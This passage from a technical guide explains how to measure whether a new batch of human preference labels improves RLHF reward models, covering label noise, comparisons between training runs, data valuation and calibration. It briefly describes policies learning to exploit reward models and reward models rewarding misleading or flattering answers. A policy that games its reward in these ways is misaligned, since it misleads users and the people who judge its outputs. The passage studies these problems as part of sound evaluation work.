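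If Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers erred equally often, their 63% agreement rate is consistent with a flip rate of about 0.25 for each group. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' flip rate was 0.37.

In the running example, the two reward models agreed with the labels on 70% and 72% of the held-out pairs. If the flip rate is 0.25, a perfect model would score 75%, so the true accuracies are 90% and 94%, and the new batch reduced the true error rate from 10% to 6%. If the flip rate is 0.10, the true accuracies are 75% and 77.5%.

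People often treat the rate at which raters agree with each other as the highest score a model can reach, but the table shows that a model can score higher. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls its experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound and concludes that a model with 65.7% had closed most of the gap. But the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. A model that always chose the majority label would match every label on those pairs and two thirds of the labels on the rest, about 86% in all. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which scores automated methods against human comparisons of statements, calculates the ceiling correctly. Two judgements of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time, but the paper finds that a scorer could match up to 87.1% of the judgements.

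A reward model can be more accurate than the people who labeled its training data, because training averages over many of their errors. Anthropic's largest reward model matched the judgments of the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

The formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to the reward model's errors, but often they are related. If hurried raters favour long answers and the reward model has learned the same bias, both will be wrong on the same pairs, and the errors will *raise* the observed accuracy. Only better labels will fix this, because more test pairs labelled the same way would carry the same bias.

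### One label or three?

A team can reduce the flip rate in its test set by asking several people about each pair. Nie and colleagues tried this for Meta's chat characters. Three raters judged each pair, and the researchers built three training sets from the results: only the pairs with a unanimous verdict, all the labels including contradictory ones, or one randomly chosen label per pair. They tested each reward model on pairs with one random label and on pairs with a unanimous verdict. These are the accuracies for pointwise reward models, which score each answer separately:

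| Training data | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.01% | 66.84% |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.02% | 70.86% |
| All labels | 58.94% | 70.59% |
| One random label per pair | 60.18% | 70.96% |

Training seems to have done almost nothing when measured on single labels, but it added about four points on unanimous pairs. Reward models that read both answers together showed the same pattern less starkly, gaining 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels and 5 to 6 on unanimous pairs. Nie and colleagues conclude that measuring improvement requires consensus labels, but single labels are good enough for training.

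The flip-rate formula explains much of this but not all of it. At a flip rate of 0.25, three raters who agree are all wrong only 3.6% of the time. A baseline that scores 66.84% on unanimous pairs should then score 59.1% on single labels, almost exactly what Nie and colleagues measured. The trained models should have scored about 61.2% but scored one to two points lower. The shortfall could be chance, or training may have helped mainly with clear cases.

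Their conclusion about measurement needs qualifying, because the comparison gave the unanimous test three labels for every one in the other test, whereas a buyer of labels has a fixed budget. Suppose that budget covers 1,000 labels and the flip rate, e, is 0.25 on every pair. For detecting a gain, a test set of n pairs is about as useful as n(1 − 2e)² perfectly labelled pairs.

| How the team spends 1,000 labels | Pairs in the test | Flip rate of the final label | Worth in perfect pairs |
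|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 1,000 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Three labels each, majority decides | 333 | 0.156 | 158 |
| Three labels each, unanimous pairs only | 146 | 0.036 | 126 |

Labeling many examples once is much better than labeling a few repeatedly. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reached a similar conclusion about training data, provided that examples are cheap and raters are good enough.

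Real noise varies between pairs, so suppose instead that half the pairs are toss-ups and raters never err on the rest. The average flip rate is still 0.25, and 1,000 single labels are still worth 250 perfect pairs. Of 333 triple-labelled pairs, all three raters agree on the 167 clear ones and, by chance, on about 42 toss-ups. That unanimous set is worth 133 perfect pairs, still well below 250. On these assumptions, it is worth more than the single labels only if toss-ups outnumber clear cases by more than eight to one among the pairs that the old and new reward models rank in opposite order. This could happen late in a project, when both models already rank the clear cases correctly.

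Extra labels on each pair make more sense when prompts are scarce, or when the team has already paid for the labels, as Meta had. If a team has only 333 medical questions from real patients, one label on each is worth 83 perfectly labeled pairs, and three labels with a majority vote are worth 158. In either case, a majority vote uses more of the information than requiring unanimity if errors are equally likely on every pair, but requiring unanimity works better if the errors are concentrated in pairs where the choice is close.

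Unanimous pairs are also easier. A reward model can improve on them without improving on the close calls that make up later batches, so a team that uses a consensus set should also report a result on ordinary pairs.

### Error, taste and answers without a preference

Some disagreement arises because people want different things or have no view at all. We have left these cases out so far by treating every label as either right or wrong.

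The planted checks can partly separate stable differences between raters from inconsistency within each rater. Two raters with the same taste should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier choices. If raters match their own earlier choices on 85% of repeated items but match each other on only 70% of shared items, the 15-point gap comes from stable differences between them, which may be in taste or in how they read the instructions. If they also match their own choices only 70% of the time, taste explains little of the disagreement, and the labels themselves are unstable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* shows that agreement also depends heavily on the question. Its raters reached an alpha of 0.61 on whether two answers had a similar form, but only 0.33 on whether they had a similar meaning.

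Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers have neglected this last possibility. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. The paper calls such answers non-attitudes and distinguishes them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and from measurement artifacts, such as a label from a rater who misread the task. It counts only the remaining labels as genuine preferences.

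In PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100, one person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real preference, and 14 as constructed preferences. This classification rests on the researchers' own reading of the content, and the shares apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to preference labels in general.

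Their second dataset, PluriHarms, has people rate how harmful a request is. When a rater scored two wordings of the same request, the scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because consistent raters judged requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Part of that difference may arise because a person who gives almost everything a 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, it is a reason not to assume that inconsistent raters only add random error around the same average.

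There are good replies to the critique, several of which the paper discusses. Choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than scoring one out of 100, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such choices reflect stable preferences. Random inconsistency also averages out over many labels. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its labels in half and estimated the overall preferences from each half, and the estimates had a reliability of about 0.97. This test would not detect a bias shared by all raters, because the bias would be in both halves. Ghafouri and colleagues also have not shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, and they call this an open question.

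The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. A careless rater needs retraining or replacing. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, the instructions need work. Showing raters the same item twice won't reveal this problem, because each rater is consistent. If raters have real differences of taste, the team needs to decide whose taste the product should follow. If it discards the minority's labels as errors, it chooses the majority's taste without noticing. The team can drop prompts like "Hello".

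### How much noise training can stand

Wrong labels do less damage in training data than in test data. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed some of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of up to seven billion parameters. They report that performance fell little until 30% to 40% of the labels were reversed. With 30% reversed, most of the models kept between 88% and 95% of their original accuracy on test pairs, and the worst kept 79%.

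The flip-rate formula shows why. If people prefer the better answer 80% of the time and someone then reverses 30% of the labels, the better answer still wins 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 62% of the time. It still ranks first, but the gap in scores that fits those labels drops from 1.39 to 0.49. Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage too, with the models' predicted probabilities moving closer to 50%. The shrinkage matters because Razin and colleagues found that a policy learns slowly from a reward model that gives all answers similar scores.

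Accuracy that "largely held up" may still have fallen by more than the gain being measured. A model that keeps 93% of an accuracy of 72% falls to 67%, a loss more than twice the two-point gain in the running example. Random reversals are also less harmful than systematic errors. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, more data will reinforce that preference in the reward model.

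Some teams therefore try to find the bad labels. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data and averaged their predictions for each training pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average contradicted the human label, even though the models had trained on it. A reward model trained only on the 20% of pairs whose labels had the lowest average support did worse than chance, and reversing those labels made them useful. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the best-supported validation pairs and 16% of the worst-supported. This method is a good way to choose which pairs in a new batch a person should read first, but using it to correct labels automatically is risky, because models trained on the same data share its biases and their average will go against any unusual but sincere preference.

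Reliability weighting instead uses estimates of how reliable each rater is. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) start by guessing the correct label for each pair. They use these guesses to estimate how often each rater chooses A, B or a tie when each of those is correct. They then update the guesses, giving reliable raters more influence, and repeat both steps until the estimates stabilize. They drop pairs whose final label is a tie and give pairs on which reliable raters agree more weight in training.

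The gains were mostly modest. On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the method raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%. A Qwen model gained about one point on that test and lost about one on another. SimPO, a variant of DPO that had performed very badly on a second dataset, improved much more. Most of the benefit for the Llama model came from re-estimating the labels, since weighting the pairs without re-estimating their labels gave a win rate of only 35.8%. Re-estimating also produced far more ties, 29% compared with 12% when raters' votes counted equally, so much of the cleaning consisted of labeling pairs as having no clear winner.

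The method needs several labels per pair, which a buyer of 10,000 single labels doesn't have. The team could still use the 500 overlapping pairs to identify a rater whose labels should be removed, although Huang and colleagues found that very low reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very little. However the team cleans its training data, it shouldn't use its old reward model to clean the held-out pairs. That would remove the pairs on which the old model's preferences differ from people's, so the team couldn't measure whether a new model had learned to match people's preferences on them.

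## Training with and without the new batch

Even a carefully labeled batch can add nothing to a model that has already learned the same preferences from older data. To find out what the 10,000 new pairs contribute, the team has to train models that differ only in how they use those pairs.

### Four training runs

The basic comparison needs two runs with today's recipe, one on the 40,000 old pairs and one on all 50,000. Two more runs help explain the result. The accuracies in this table are invented.

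| Run | Training pairs | Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Old-only | 40,000 old | 70.0% |
| Full | 40,000 old, 10,000 new | 72.0% |
| Swap | 30,000 old, 10,000 new | 71.5% |
| AI-label | 40,000 old, 10,000 new with labels from a language model | 71.2% |

The engineers use the same starting model, code, filtering rules and test pairs in every run. For the swap run, they remove 10,000 old pairs by deleting whole conversations at random. For the AI-label run, they keep the new prompts and answers, hide the raters' choices, and use a language model to pick the better answer.

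The full run beats the old-only run by 2.0 points, which is the effect of adding the batch. The swap run has no more data than the old-only run but does 1.5 points better, so the new pairs are more useful than the old ones they replaced. Putting the 10,000 old pairs back adds only 0.5 points, so most of the gain in this example comes from the new pairs being better rather than from having more data. If the swap run had only matched the old-only run, the new pairs would have been no better than the old ones, and the whole gain would have come from volume.

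With machine labels, the new prompts and answers still bring 1.2 of the 2.0 points, so the human labels account for the other 0.8. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the human-labelled batch costs more than a hundred times as much as a synthetic one. If the raters wrote the prompts, the AI-label run still benefits from that part of their work. The test labels must come from people in all four runs, because a test labelled by the same language model would favour the AI-label run. Gaps of 0.5 or 0.8 points on 2,000 pairs could easily be due to chance, so a real team would need more evidence before acting on them.

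Reward models take less compute to train than policies, so the team can reasonably train all four versions as reward models and only the old-only and full versions as policies. If four reward models are still too many, the team should drop the swap run first. Any pairs it buys next will be both fresh and additional, so separating those two effects rarely changes the decision to buy. The AI-label run is more useful because it can show that the team should stop paying for human labels. The old-only run is the baseline for the other three, so it is necessary even though nobody will use that model.

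Smaller runs also save compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes screening new data sources for midtraining, a stage between the first training on general text and fine-tuning. The developers trained smaller models for less time, taking half of the data from the mixture used in their previous large run and half from the new source. A similar test for preference data would compare a model trained on 20,000 old pairs with one trained on 10,000 old and 10,000 new pairs. The new pairs would make up half of the data instead of a fifth, so their effect should be easier to see, but the result would be weaker evidence of their effect in the real mixture.

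### Anthropic's comparison at equal size

In 2022, Bai and colleagues ran a large version of the swap comparison with equal-sized datasets. They had already found that raters preferred a policy trained on weekly updated data to one trained without it. But the updated policy also used about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, such as a reward model that could process 2,048 tokens (word pieces) of a conversation instead of 1,024. Either advantage might have explained the result.

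Bai and colleagues ran the equal-size test by training two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and only for helpfulness. Raters again preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from all three stages of data collection rather than only the first.

The mixture replaced two thirds of the old data, compared with a quarter in the running example's swap run. The two policies were also trained on different prompts, because each used the prompts from its own comparisons, along with some that a model had generated. In Nie and colleagues' live test, newer prompts alone raised engagement, so newer prompts may also explain part of Anthropic's result. A team can avoid this problem by training every policy on the same prompts.

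### Other differences between the runs

Adding data usually means more training. With 100 pairs per step, one pass takes 400 steps through the old pairs and 500 through all of them. If the full run produces a better model, the extra 100 updates may be part of the reason. Giving the old-only run 500 steps introduces another difference, since the model then sees a quarter of its pairs twice and may start to memorise them. One pass each is the better main comparison because that is how the team would train in practice. The team can then train a second old-only model for 500 steps. If it does as well as the full-run model, the new pairs weren't needed. In both cases, the schedule that lowers the learning rate (the size of each update) should fit the length of the run. The swap run avoids the difference in training length because it has as many pairs as the old-only run.

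The learning rate itself can decide which dataset looks better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small language model on a large collection of web text and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original collection won at one learning rate, and the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. They explain the reversal by approximating the effect of a single training step:

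change in test loss ≈ −η × a + (η² / 2) × c

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the step's direction matches the direction that lowers the test loss, and c measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. Suppose one dataset has a = 1.0 and c = 8, and another has a = 0.8 and c = 2. The first lowers the loss more at η = 0.01 (by 0.0096 against 0.0079), but the second lowers it more at η = 0.1 (by 0.07 against 0.06).

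A recipe tuned on the 40,000 old pairs gives the old-only run an advantage. The new data gets the advantage if engineers keep adjusting the settings until it improves the model and never retune the baseline. The fair solution is to try the same three or four learning rates in every run, choose the best for each on separate validation pairs, and only then use the test pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest using a tiny learning rate in small trial runs, which takes less compute. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the small model's ranking of the datasets and a larger, fully tuned model's ranking above 0.95. But they studied pretraining on web text, so their result doesn't show that the method works for reward models. The bias from tuning may also be smaller for preference data, because the old-only and full runs share most of their pairs and probably have similar best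 settings.

Training the existing reward model further on the new batch saves time, but that run differs from the old-only run in its number of updates and in the order of the data, with the new pairs always last. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) found that image classifiers trained on half of a dataset, and then trained further when the rest arrived, did worse on unseen images than classifiers trained from scratch on everything. The effect may be weaker for reward models, which always start from an already trained language model, but starting every run from the same checkpoint, one trained on none of the new pairs, avoids it. The new batch can also leak into the old-only run indirectly, if a reward model trained on the batch picked the answers that the starting policy learned to imitate.

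Policy runs are also harder to compare because the two reward models may score answers on different scales. If the typical gap between two answers is 1.0 in one reward model and 1.2 in the other, a β of 0.1 restrains the second policy only as much as a β of 0.083 would restrain the first. The second policy will drift further, and a difference in quality may come from that drift rather than from the new data. The team can rescale both sets of scores to the same spread on a common set of answers, and compare the policies at similar KL divergences.

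No training setting can separate the effects of changes that arrived with the batch. If the vendor brought in new raters, the team rewrote the instructions and the prompts shifted towards coding in the same week, the full run shows only their combined effect. The old pairs planted in the delivery can show whether the raters' standard has changed. The team can also generate new answers to old prompts and have the same raters compare them, which keeps the prompts fixed while the answers change. A change in topics is easier to handle, because the engineers can choose old pairs for the swap run that keep the topic mix the same.

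### Combining old and new pairs

The value of a batch also depends on what the team does with its older data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of preference collection, using a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In each round, this model compared pairs of answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a much smaller reward model on the newest round only, on all the rounds together, or on a sample from all the rounds no larger than one round.

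Training on all the data worked best. The equal-size sample did slightly better than the newest round alone, so the older pairs were still useful. All three did far better than stopping after the first round, where the policy's true score turned negative once it had drifted far enough from its starting point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, so a fourth batch of the same quality may show a smaller gain than the second did in a with-and-without comparison.

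The benefit of using all the data is probably smaller for the running example. A reward model with only 1,000 pairs gains more from extra data than one with 40,000. The simulated rater also never changed its standards or made careless mistakes, so two of the main reasons for discarding old human labels did not apply.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting each round's policy. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round couldn't recover once they had learned to exploit an earlier reward model. A team that continues from last month's policy may therefore conclude that a good new batch is useless, when the actual problem is that the policy learned to exploit the reward model in an earlier round.

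For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. A reward model has to judge a wide range of answers, so it benefits from the variety that older pairs add to its training data. DPO changes the probabilities of the particular answers in its training pairs, so Meta wanted those answers to resemble what the current policy writes.

If the team in the running example does the same, its DPO comparison should train one policy on the 10,000 new pairs and another on the latest 10,000 old pairs. Using all 40,000 old pairs would change both the amount and the age of the data. Meta also dropped pairs in which the rater only slightly preferred one answer. If a team does this and the new batch has more such pairs than the old data, 10,000 delivered pairs may shrink to 6,000 training pairs, and the team should report both numbers.

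### Which part of the batch helped

If the full run shows that the new batch helps, the team may want to know which raters, topics or weeks to pay for again. The direct method is to retrain without one group. With 25 raters, however, each contributes only about 400 pairs, or 0.8% of the training data, and removing so few will rarely change the accuracy measurably. Larger groups work better, such as topics, weeks or all the raters who did badly on the planted checks. Losing any data can lower accuracy, so the team should also do a comparison run that leaves out the same number of pairs at random.

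Leaving out one group at a time is misleading when groups overlap. Suppose the new batch contains writing, advice and coding pairs, and the team measures how much adding each combination of these groups to the old data improves on training with the old data alone. The gains below are invented.

| New pairs added to the old data | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Writing | 1.2 |
| Advice | 1.2 |
| Coding | 0.6 |
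| Writing and advice | 1.4 |
| Writing and coding | 1.8 |
| Advice and coding | 1.8 |
| All three | 2.0 |

Removing the coding pairs from the full batch lowers the score by 0.6 points, while removing either the writing or the advice pairs lowers it by only 0.2. The writing and advice pairs have much the same effect on the model, so removing one group matters less when the other remains. Coding looks like the most valuable group only because of this overlap.

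The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, accounts for this overlap. A group's Shapley value is the average gain from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the groups one at a time. Coding always adds 0.6. Writing adds 1.2 when it comes before advice and 0.2 when it comes after, so its value is 0.7, and advice gets the same. The three values sum to the full gain of 2.0, whereas the leave-one-out figures sum to 1.0. A team that wants to know which single group it could drop should use the leave-one-out figures, but the Shapley values are better for deciding how much each group contributed.

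The number of training runs needed to compute exact Shapley values roughly doubles with each added group, reaching 511 for nine groups. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to nine for DPO and similar methods by training one policy per group and adding up the changes in log-probability. If an answer's log-probability is −45 in the starting model, −43 after training on writing and −44 after training on coding, the estimate for both groups together is −45 + 2 + 1 = −42. In tests on nine parts of UltraFeedback, the estimates differed from those of models actually trained on the combined groups by at most twice the usual difference between repeated runs.

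The shortcut estimates the effect of training on one group of preference pairs after another, but most teams mix all their pairs together. It also scores only existing answers, so it can't show what the combined policy would write. An error of twice the run-to-run variation may be larger than the difference between two topics in a single batch.

Diehl and Wilson (2025) raise a more basic objection to Shapley and leave-one-out values in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. Both values depend on choices that reasonable people make differently, such as how to score a model and what to do with combinations too small to train on. One software package ignores combinations of fewer than five examples by default, and many of its users may not notice. Different choices can rank the same data quite differently, so someone with an interest in the result can search for a choice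 that favours them. In the running example, every run includes the 40,000 old pairs, so small combinations are mostly not a problem, but the choice of score still is. A vendor paid by Shapley value would have a good reason to argue over the test set, so the buyer should settle on one before anyone sees the results.

Influence functions estimate the effect of each training pair without retraining the model. They compare the direction in which a pair pushes the reward model with the direction that would improve it on a small set of trusted pairs, and correct for the curvature of the training loss. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this to Anthropic's helpfulness data, using trusted pairs in which the better answer was also short. Human checkers judged 47 of the 100 pairs the method ranked most harmful to be mislabelled,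 compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Preparing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours of computing, and around 50 trusted pairs were enough. The trusted pairs have to resemble the training data, because the method did much worse when they came from another dataset.

For now, influence scores are better for choosing which pairs a person should reread than for choosing which to delete. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) removed the worst-scoring 10% of about 8,500 summary comparisons and retrained from the original checkpoint. Accuracy rose by at most 1.5%, which wasn't statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

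### What the human label adds

The AI-label run matters more than the rest of the comparison if machine labels can match human ones. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, report that machine labels can do even better. They trained a small model, with at most half a billion parameters, on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and used it to label the other 70%. They took a large gap between the small model's scores for two answers as a sign of confidence. Then they trained bigger policies with DPO, using either the most confident 30% of the machine labels or all of them weighted by confidence.

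The figures below show how often a separate reward model scored a trained policy's answer above the answer from that policy's starting model. The data is Anthropic's.

| Policy and data | All human labels | Most confident 30% of machine labels | All machine labels, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, helpfulness | 70.2% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
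| OPT-1.3B, both | 71.9% | 67.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 65.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 58.5% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 72.7% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

The confident subset clearly beat full human labelling on harmlessness, tied with it on helpfulness and lost to it on the combined data. Weighting by confidence gave the stronger result, winning five of six comparisons. However, each figure comes from a single run, and no person judged the answers. Each policy was also compared with its own starting model rather than a shared one. That starting model had been trained to imitate the answers marked as preferred in the policy's own set of labels, so a policy could do well partly because its starting model was poor.

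The small model also still needed human labels to learn from, and it agreed with the remaining human labels on only about 63% to 69% of pairs. On Anthropic's data, machine and human labels gave similar results when used on the same pairs without confidence weighting. A 13-billion-parameter OPT policy scored 56.7% with machine labels and 56.9% with human labels, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy scored 81.4% with machine labels and 78.8% with human labels.

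For the running example, the closest equivalent is to have the old-only reward model label the new batch. If its labels work as well as the raters' labels, the new human judgements added little to what the model had already learned from the first 40,000. That result wouldn't show that the team could have done without human labels from the beginning. To test whether a general-purpose language model could replace the raters, the team should use one that has never been given the team's data.

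Afzali and colleagues simultaneously changed who labelled the pairs and how much each pair counted. A fairer test would apply the same confidence weights to the human labels. If the human-labelled run then performs as well, the advantage came from giving less weight to close calls, and the team can get it without replacing its raters.

A poor result from the AI-label run isn't conclusive either. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats machine labels as reflecting preferences that may differ systematically from people's. In that paper, correcting for the bias worked better than simply mixing human and machine labels, which is what the AI-label run does. The team can study this bias by reading a hundred of the pairs where the labels differ, because it has both a human and a machine label for all 10,000 pairs. If most of the differences come from careless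 human choices, the machine labels may be good enough. If the raters often caught problems that the language model missed, such as a broken link or advice that wouldn't work, the team should keep paying people to label that kind of prompt.

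## Scoring the reward model: accuracy, calibration and the choice of test set

The with-and-without runs give the team at least two reward models to compare on its 2,000 held-out pairs. Each reward model scores both answers in every pair, and the team records the gap, which is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. Choosing the test pairs takes more thought than scoring them, because the choice can change a reward model's accuracy by more than adding a new batch does.

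### Ranking accuracy and log loss

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. Random guessing gets 50%. The measure is easy to explain, but it counts a score gap of 0.01 and a gap of 4 as equally correct.

Unlike accuracy, log loss takes into account the size of the gap between the two answers' scores. It is the Bradley-Terry loss used in training, averaged over held-out pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that training a reward model is logistic regression on score differences. Log loss is a standard test score for logistic regression. Lower is better, and a model that gives every answer the same score gets 0.69.

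Here are four held-out pairs with invented gaps:

| Pair | Gap, old model | Loss, old model | Gap, new model | Loss, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 1.70 | −0.3 | 0.85 |
| Average | | 0.68 | | 0.37 |

Both models rank three of the four pairs correctly, so accuracy stays at 75%, but log loss nearly halves. About two thirds of the improvement comes from the fourth pair, which the new model still gets wrong, but by much less. A batch of data can shift many gaps in the right direction without moving any across zero, and a team that looks only at accuracy would miss this.

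The weakness of log loss is that a few pairs can dominate it. A gap of −8 adds about 8 to the total, as much as eleven or twelve pairs on which the model has no preference, and the cause may be a wrong label. Reading the twenty pairs with the highest loss is useful because the correctly labelled ones may reveal a flaw that a policy could exploit. Bai and colleagues found such a flaw when they tested Anthropic's reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It ranked 86% of them correctly but was confidently wrong on three, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly favoured an explanation of US presidential elections that put the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538.

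### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if people prefer the higher-scored answer as often as the score gap implies. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the implied rate as 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is now the higher score minus the lower. A gap of 2 implies 88%. If people choose the higher-scored answer in only 75% of such pairs, the model is overconfident, and the gap should have been 1.1. If they choose it in 95%, the model is underconfident.

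To check this, the team sorts the held-out pairs into bins by the size of the gap and compares the implied and observed rates in each bin. These figures are invented, but they match the running example's reward model, which ranks 1,440 of 2,000 pairs correctly:

| Size of gap | Pairs | Implied rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 800 | 62% | 62% |
| 1 to 2 | 700 | 82% | 75% |
| Above 2 | 500 | 92% | 84% |

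Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between the two rates, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |observed rate − implied rate|

The expected calibration error here is 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.07 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.0445, or about 4.5 percentage points. The model is well calibrated on close pairs and overconfident on the rest.

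Shen and colleagues point out an easy mistake in this calculation, which is to use the implied probability of the answer that people *chose*. Every pair above 50% is then correct by definition and every pair below 50% is wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated model appears to have a large error. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) avoids this by using the probability of whichever answer scored higher, as in the table above. Shen and colleagues instead enter every pair twice, once in each order, which gives the same ECE.

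The number of bins also affects the measured ECE. With 2,000 pairs in 20 equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 72% accuracy would still have a measured ECE of about 0.035, because chance differences in small bins don't cancel out. With four bins, it would be about 0.016. The team should use few bins, and the same ones for both models. Bai and colleagues kept 35% of their data for testing when they measured calibration, instead of the usual 5%, to get better statistics.

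A reward model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero but is useless, so a low ECE doesn't prove that a reward model is good. Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and measured an ECE of 0.183 on a public benchmark. After they reversed 30% of the training labels, the ECE fell to 0.086 because the noise had moved the predictions towards 50%. If a new batch lowers ECE, the team should check that log loss has fallen too, since log loss penalises both bad calibration and uninformative scores.

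### Why calibration matters for training a policy

If every gap is too wide by the same factor, the team can divide all the scores by one number, chosen to minimise log loss on separate validation pairs. This doesn't affect accuracy, and in policy training it has the same effect as a larger penalty for drift.

Uneven overconfidence is more harmful, because the policy learns to raise its *average* score. Suppose that opening an answer with a compliment raises the score by 4 on 20% of prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 80%. The average effect is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.4, so training makes compliments more common. If people's choices on the first group of prompts justify an increase of only 1.5, the average effect should be 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1, and training should make compliments rarer. A reward model that adds 4 and one that adds 1.5 would rank every pair the same way, so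 ranking accuracy can't detect this problem.

In the Anthropic project, reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident: people agreed with their rankings a little more often than the score gaps implied. Bai and colleagues saw this calibration as a reason to trust the scores during policy training. If a policy reliably scores one point above another, people should prefer its answers about 73% of the time. This holds only for answers like those in the training data and scores within the tested range. They found serious failures when training pushed scores much higher.

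Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and fell further as they raised the threshold. Before applying it, they shifted each model's scores to the same average on the test set, because the level of the scores is arbitrary. Very good answers are harder to tell apart, they are rare in the training data, and their scores are close together. A policy writes more such answers as it improves, so a team should repeat this test with both reward models.

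A change that improves a reward model's accuracy can also distort its scores. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained using the strength of each rater's preference. Before computing the loss, Meta's team subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores. The margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for near-ties. With a margin of 3, a pair that already has a gap of 3 still has a loss of 0.69, so training keeps widening the gap. Accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, and average accuracy from 62.5% to 62.9%. But the scores also moved towards two extremes, and more so with these margins than with smaller ones. Touvron and colleagues concluded that calibration needed more work, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. With margins, the training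 loss also no longer matches the Bradley-Terry curve, so a team can't assume that a gap of 2 still means an 88% chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring response.

They do call their reward models well calibrated, but in a looser sense. Three people rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 7, and average reward scores rose with the ratings. This supports using the score to judge single answers, but it doesn't test whether the gap between two scores implies the right probability that one answer is preferred to the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley-Terry score isn't a probability, so a product that needs a probability, for example to decide when to block an answer, has to convert the scores first.

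Calibration measured on held-out pairs may also not hold once the policy's answers change. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested this on questions with known answers, where the reward is an estimated probability that the policy's answer is correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. So a reward can stay calibrated while a policy learns from it, at least in a short run with a small model. But that experiment had an answer key for every question. To check calibration for human preferences, the team would have to buy new labels on the new policy's answers.

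### Accuracy for a DPO model

A team that uses DPO can compute all of these measures by scoring each answer with its implicit reward, which is β times the answer's log-ratio.

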